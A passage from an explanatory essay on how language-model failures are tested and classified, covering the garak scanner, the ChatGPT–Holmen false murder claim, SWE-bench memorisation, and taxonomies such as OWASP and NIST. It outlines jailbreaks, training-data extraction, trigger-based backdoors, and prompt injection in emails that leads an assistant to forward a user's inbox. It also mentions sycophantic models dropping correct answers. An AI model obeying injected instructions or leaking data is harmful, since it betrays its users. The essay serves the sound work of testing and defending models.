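These are upper limits, and the real number could be zero. But leaking 10,000 private phone numbers is much worse than giving 10,000 wrong opening times, so a test large enough for ordinary errors may be far too small for leaks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 which found that demonstrating very small failure rates takes a very large number of trials.

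The failure rate may also be higher in use than in testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that jailbreaks and unfamiliar inputs can make rare failures much more common. Someone trying to extract personal data would repeat whichever prompt works best, as Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

One reproduced failure is more conclusive, because no number of clean prompts can disprove it.

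### A worked example: garak

garak is a free, open-source scanner from NVIDIA that tests language models for many kinds of failure. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts designed to provoke a particular failure. By default it collects five replies to each prompt. Detectors, which range from simple word searches to small language models, then judge the replies. According to garak's *Understanding detectors*, the probes often generate tens of thousands of outputs, so the judging has to be automatic.

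The program can test commercial models through their developer interfaces, without access to the weights. It can also run downloaded models, including quantised ones in the GGUF format, so a tester could run the same probes before and after quantisation and compare the results.

**Glitch tokens.** The garak probe for glitch tokens asks a model to repeat strings from a fixed list, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". The model fails if its reply doesn't contain the string. The list is based on glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found in older GPT models, so it may miss those of a newer model with a different vocabulary. The probe is off by default, so a standard scan does not test for glitch tokens.

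**False claims.** Another garak probe presents false statements and checks whether the model rejects them. The main detector is a small classifier that looks for a refutation, and the model fails if the classifier finds none. Other detectors search for particular phrases, use a second model to look for a contradiction, or check for a safety message.

The choice of detector can change the result completely. AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, lists a scan of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The detectors all judged 150 answers:

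| What the detector looks for | Answers passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A refutation, using the classifier | 113 | 75.3% |
| A contradiction | 69 | 46.0% |
| Phrases typical of a refutation | 67 | 44.7% |
| A safety message | 1 | 0.7% |

The last figure is not alarming by itself, because a model can correct a false statement without adding a safety message. The gap between the first three figures is more troubling, because they all come from methods meant to recognise a correction. garak lists the classifier's accuracy as 95.06%. At that accuracy it would misjudge about 150 of 3,000 answers, too many to establish a failure rate below 0.1%.

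**Invented software packages.** Programmers often use packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for someone to install it. garak prompts the model for code in seven programming languages, and the model fails the test if its code uses a package missing from a stored list.

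This standard is clearer than judging whether an answer refutes a claim, but the lists go out of date. The default list for Python is from October 2024, so a current model could fail for recommending a real package from 2026. According to garak, a model can also wrongly pass if somebody has since published a package under the name it invented, and that package might be an attacker's.

The garak leakage probes test whether a model replays its training data, using passages from Harry Potter, other literature, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Some probes remove a name and ask the model to fill it in, and garak records a failure if the reply contains the right name. Others ask the model to continue a passage, and garak records a failure if the reply starts with the expected text.

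Neither the missing-name test nor the continuation test is a strong test of memorisation. In the missing-name test, a model could know a character's name from reviews or work it out from the passage, so the test needs a control with books published after the model was trained. The continuation test can miss a leak if the model writes a polite introduction before the copied text, because the reply then starts with the wrong words.

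### How to read a clean scan

A perfect score can be based on very few replies. In another AVID entry, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed all 36 attempts at a probe based on the repeated-word attack, but even if the attempts were independent, its true failure rate could be as high as 8%.

Several replies to the same prompt may not be independent. At five replies per prompt, 3,000 replies come from 600 prompts. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test has 600 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate when the test finds no failures is 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

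garak's *Reporting* describes confidence intervals calculated by bootstrapping, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. This is a poor guide when there are no failures, because every new sample also contains none. A plain bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0%, while the rule of three still gives a useful upper limit. If the program has no data on a detector's accuracy, the interval also assumes that the detector is perfect.

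The report also gives the share of prompts that produced at least one failure. If one of five replies to a prompt is a failure, the failure rate is 20% per reply but 100% per prompt. The per-prompt rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

Testers can check the probes with the program's artificial model, which always returns an empty reply. An empty reply contains no invented packages or leaked text, so it should pass the package and replay tests. It should fail the tests that require repeating a token or refuting a claim. A good score on the package and replay tests therefore means little by itself, as does a low hallucination rate.

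garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and warns against comparing scores from different probes. The program also rates each result against a group of recent models. As garak's *Calibration* explains, a model can do well in this comparison and still have a low pass rate, because the others did badly too.

Users can combine the results into a single score from 1 to 5, but garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes relying on this score instead of the full report as "a security risk". The score leaves out the lower-priority probes, including the one for glitch tokens, so a model could fail that probe on every string without affecting its score.

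## Failures that cross the categories, and other classifications

Scanners such as garak test for one kind of failure at a time, but a single answer can contain several. In March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim. It also said that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son.

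Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the invented boys were about as far apart in age as his own.

### Where the true details came from

The murder story is a hallucination, so it belongs in the behavioural category. The true details would be leakage only if they came from the model's parameters. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and that noyb published a screenshot of the answer rather than the whole conversation. The details may therefore have come from something he typed. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it has not published evidence of this. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or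 four other chatbots.

Coincidence is also more plausible than it sounds. Suppose a model inventing a life story gets the home town right, and the number and sex of the children right, each one time in 20. It would get both right one time in 400. If 100,000 people looked themselves up, about 250 would see a false story with those details correct, and they would be much more likely to complain than people whose stories were entirely wrong.

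A tester with access to the old model could check for memorised information about Holmen by asking about him many times in new chats, with web search off, and asking about invented Norwegian names as a control. If Trondheim and three sons came up much more often for Holmen than for the invented names, the model's parameters would contain something about him.

### Correcting an answer about a private person

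noyb's complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model until its results about Holmen are accurate, and suggests a fine. One way to do this would be to teach the model the truth about his family, but that would put more of his personal data into the parameters. Training the model to say that it does not know him would avoid both the false story and the leak.

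OpenAI told Euronews that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that web search had since made it more accurate. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but objects that the false information may still be in the model. According to noyb, OpenAI said in an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth that it could block the date on certain prompts but not correct it.

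That objection assumes that the model contains the false information. According to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, Hamburg's regulator argued the opposite in 2024, saying that language models do not contain personal data and that regulators should therefore look at the outputs of the whole system. The EDPB later refused to adopt any such general rule. Even if a model contains memorised personal data, an invented murder is different, because the training data may have contained no such story. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no link between Holmen's name and any murder. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, stresses that a hallucination is new content and asks whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data.

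No regulator has settled the matter. Ireland's data protection authority took over the case in 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

### When a model has seen the test

Leakage can also spoil a test of behaviour. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The original fixes are also public, so they can end up in training data.

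OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem to try to get them to recall the benchmark. All three reproduced material from some of the problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem's description and fix, including line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them to the other models, another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

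The effect on a score is easy to estimate if the extent of memorisation is known. Suppose that a model solves a share *c* of the problems from memory and has a success rate *a* on the others. Its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

The best published score was 80.9%. If 30% of the problems were solved from memory, the success rate on the rest would be about 73%, and if half were, it would be about 62%. OpenAI did not measure this share, so nobody can correct the published scores in this way.

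Faulty tests made the problem worse. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found that 59.4% had serious defects in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the description, so a model that remembered the original fix could pass where a programmer who wrote a working fix would fail. On one such problem, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the required parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

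OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken, yet the best models were passing 80.3% of all tasks. At least ten or so percentage points of that score would therefore have to come from broken tasks. Models need not have memorised the answers to pass these, because some have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

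Whether recall counts as a failure depends on what the test is for. AA-Omniscience rewards models for remembering facts, but a coding test is supposed to measure whether a model can work out a fix, which a memorised fix does not show.

### Causes and effects

Every output of a language model depends on its parameters, including an invented birthday or a page of *Harry Potter*. "Technical" therefore seems to name a cause, while "behavioural" and "leakage" name effects. Sorting the cases by both gives a grid:

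| Origin of the failure | Broken output | Misleading output | Training data in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Glitch tokens | Invented answers, flattery | Books, lyrics, contact details |
| Poisoned training data | Gibberish after a trigger | Insecure code after a trigger | – |
| Changes after training | Gibberish after a bit flip | Insecure code after quantisation | Books recovered by fine-tuning |

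The technical category covers the broken outputs in the first column and most of the other failures in the lower two rows. It therefore overlaps with the behavioural category wherever someone has planted a misleading answer. A failure that fits the empty cell is possible in principle, since an attacker could try to train a model to recite memorised text after a trigger.

The overlap matters because the person who notices a failure usually sees only its effect. A user who asked GPT-3 about Nitrome and got an answer about curry dishes would have seen what looked like an ordinary hallucination. Fact-checking would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not that a badly trained token had caused it.

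Technical defects are still worth treating separately because a tester can compare the faulty model with a sound one. Restoring a flipped bit repairs the model, and a clean copy of a backdoored model does not respond to the trigger. A base model that invents birthdays has no such sound version, because a well-calibrated one has to make some errors of this kind. Memorisation is harder to classify. The Munich court found that the lyrics were in the parameters, which suggests a technical defect, but the training had worked as designed. Memorisation can even help testers, and Microsoft's scanner uses it to recover backdoor triggers.

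### A model that never hallucinates

Reducing one kind of failure can increase another. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucinating entirely by repeating random texts from error-free training data. All of its output would then be leaked training data.

It would also be a poor language model. If the training data contains *N* different texts, the model gives each a probability of 1/*N*, and no model can do better on those texts on average. But it gives every other text a probability of zero, so the −log *p* penalty for a new text is infinite. To be useful, a model has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen, and some of those will be false. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical studies with a similar result. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full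 range of valid text.

Reducing leakage does not always increase hallucination, or vice versa, since a model that always says "I don't know" avoids both. The two goals conflict when users also want answers about rare facts, as VaultGemma's weak results on general knowledge showed.

The conflict is sharper for personal data than for books. Copyright mainly protects the wording of a text, and a model can describe the plot of a novel without being able to recite it. For a telephone number, the fact and the wording are the same, so a model that answers correctly from its parameters reveals the number. With web search, a model does not need to store such facts in its parameters, but it can still disclose them.

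Real training data also contains errors, so a model that repeated it exactly would still make false statements. If the false murder story about Holmen had appeared on a website, ChatGPT could have leaked it word for word.

### How often the material appeared in training

Several of the failures seem to depend on how often something appears in the training text. Glitch tokens almost never appear, so the model does not learn to use them and can produce nonsense when it meets one. A base model is expected to make up wrong answers about facts that appear only once. Famous books and songs appear so many times that models can recite them, which leaks training text.

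The idea works well for those cases and gives developers something to measure before training. But the same low count can lead to opposite failures. If a private email address appears once in the training data, the model may invent a substitute or reproduce the address exactly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list both rare and duplicated sequences as especially easy to extract.

The number of times a secret is repeated in the training data is also not enough to predict whether a model will memorise it. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a small translation model fully memorised a secret after a few repetitions, but Google's email tool had not done so after thousands. Backdoors can depend on the clean data too, since Clarke and colleagues activated one without adding any poisoned examples.

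Other failures have little to do with frequency. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it receives the word as tokens rather than individual letters, and Kalai and colleagues got answers as high as 6 and 7 when they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot the same question. A flipped bit causes damage regardless of what the training text contained. The models in the UNESCO study could answer the climate questions correctly but abandoned their correct answers when a user objected.

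Frequency therefore helps explain glitch tokens, invented facts and recited books and lyrics. It only partly explains what happens with personal data and backdoors, and explains almost nothing about damaged weights or sycophancy.

### Other ways to classify failures

Security organisations mostly base their classifications on the attacker. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, AI 100-2, groups them by the attacker's goal: disrupting a system, corrupting its results, obtaining private information or, for generative models, getting round restrictions on misuse. Backdoors and data extraction fit easily, but the taxonomy does not cover a birthday that a model invents without being attacked.

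OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, classifies risks in applications built on language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list. One is misinformation, so the list includes wrong answers that no attacker caused. Poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information have their own categories, and a compromised model counts as a supply-chain risk. The list has no obvious place for a glitch token or a weight damaged by accident.

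The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts failures into security, ethics and performance, so it can record a biased or unreliable model without treating it as a security problem.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) sorts failures by the kind of report someone would file. An infrastructure report usually concerns the software around a model. A design-failure report describes how someone can manipulate an input to change the output. An error report covers either a single mistake within the expected error rate or a systematic one that better data could fix. The paper classifies the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT as a systematic error, together with an image classifier that mislabelled people. This makes sense for deciding what to repair, but it obscures the fact that the attack revealed real people's details.

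Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify failures by eight stages in a system's life, from collecting data to maintaining the finished product. This separates failures that share a name, such as poisoned training data and a poisoned document in a company's search index, which need different defences. The table shows roughly where the three categories fit in each scheme.

| Scheme | Technical | Behavioural | Leakage |
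|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Corrupting or disrupting a system, if deliberate | Only if an attacker causes it | Obtaining private information |
| OWASP 2025 | Poisoning, supply chain | Misinformation | Sensitive information disclosure |
| AVID | Mostly security | Mostly performance | Mostly security |
| Cattell and colleagues | Design failure or infrastructure | Single or systematic error | Systematic error |
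| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Training, packaging | Mostly use of the model | Data collection, training |

### What the three categories leave out

The most serious omission is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an attacker as instructions. The attacker does not have to be the user, and can hide instructions in a web page or an email that an assistant later reads. If the assistant then forwards the user's inbox to the attacker, none of the three categories describes the failure, because the model's parameters may be sound, it may have said nothing false, and the leaked emails were never in its training data.

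*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Langroid, a toolkit for building AI agents. An attacker could get an agent to write a malicious expression into one field of a query. The program then evaluated the expression, which could give the attacker control of the computer.

Leakage from places other than the model's parameters is also missing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mention leakage from search indexes, logs, stored memories and tool results. Protection against memorisation does not stop a search tool from letting an employee open a colleague's files.

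Bias is easier to add to the classification. A model's rejection of a single job application may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when a tester compares how the model treats different groups. The tester could give the model identical applications with different names, much as someone testing for sycophancy asks it the same question with different opinions attached. Bias would fit the behavioural category if that category's standard of correctness included equal treatment.

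A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable or too expensive to run, for example by sending requests that keep a model working for as long as possible. The model's answers could all still be correct. Six of OWASP's ten categories have no counterpart in the three-way division: prompt injection, unsafe handling of outputs, excessive permissions, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in the search index, and uncontrolled consumption.

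The three categories have these omissions because they focus on flaws in the model itself. They suit someone who wants to understand those flaws, but OWASP's list is more useful to a company that connects a model to its email or databases.

### Is a wrong answer a vulnerability?

Shifat and colleagues looked at how one existing register handles language models. They collected 295 security advisories about software connected with language models, published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The weaknesses were familiar ones, such as programs that run commands from untrusted input, and the researchers found no new class of coding error. They then sorted a random sample of 100 advisories into OWASP's categories, allowing more than one category for each:

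| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

People who want to reserve "vulnerability" for security can cite the zero in the last row. By the rule of three, fewer than about 3% of such advisories concern misinformation, so the people who file these advisories and fix the problems evidently do not use the word for wrong answers. But the sample covers only problems that people report to GitHub. Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot has no software package to file an advisory against, and Shifat and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect reporting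 habits.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger collection. Of 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in AI components, only 41 required the model itself to do something for the attack to work. Those 41 were unusually serious, with just over half rated critical. In 20 of them, a program ran code or evaluated an expression the model had written. An output that would only be wrong in a chat window can thus become a security vulnerability when software acts on it.

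Reporting wrong answers one by one also has a practical drawback. As Cattell and colleagues note, everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to its developer. A simple method for getting any message past the filter, however, is worth reporting. They propose the word "flaw" for unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated purpose and limits, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. Under their proposal, an independent panel would settle disputes between the developer and the person reporting the flaw.

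Organisers tried this in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel paid out $7,400. Its most common reason for rejecting a report was that the report showed a single failure instead of a systematic one. On the first day, the panel added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. It soon received so many individual jailbreaks that it stopped paying $50 for them.

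McGregor and colleagues doubt that "vulnerability" is always a useful word for probabilistic systems, but they still take wrong answers seriously. They cite two cases in which lawyers filed briefs containing invented precedents. The filings harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although no attacker was involved. A reporting system whose definition requires an attacker would exclude such cases.

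The term "flaw" also has a weakness, because what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer promises. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. In response, the organisers changed the documentation to say that the model was not for legal advice. The model still gave the same answers, but they no longer contradicted its stated purpose. noyb's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli makes a similar complaint about ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes, saying that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away".

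Cattell and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They propose that a use that becomes common enough should count as part of a general-purpose model's purpose, even if the developer never listed it. Legal questions might well qualify. They also accept that some failures are so serious that one instance is enough. A false murder accusation against a named person could well be one, in which case Holmen would not have to show how often ChatGPT repeated it.
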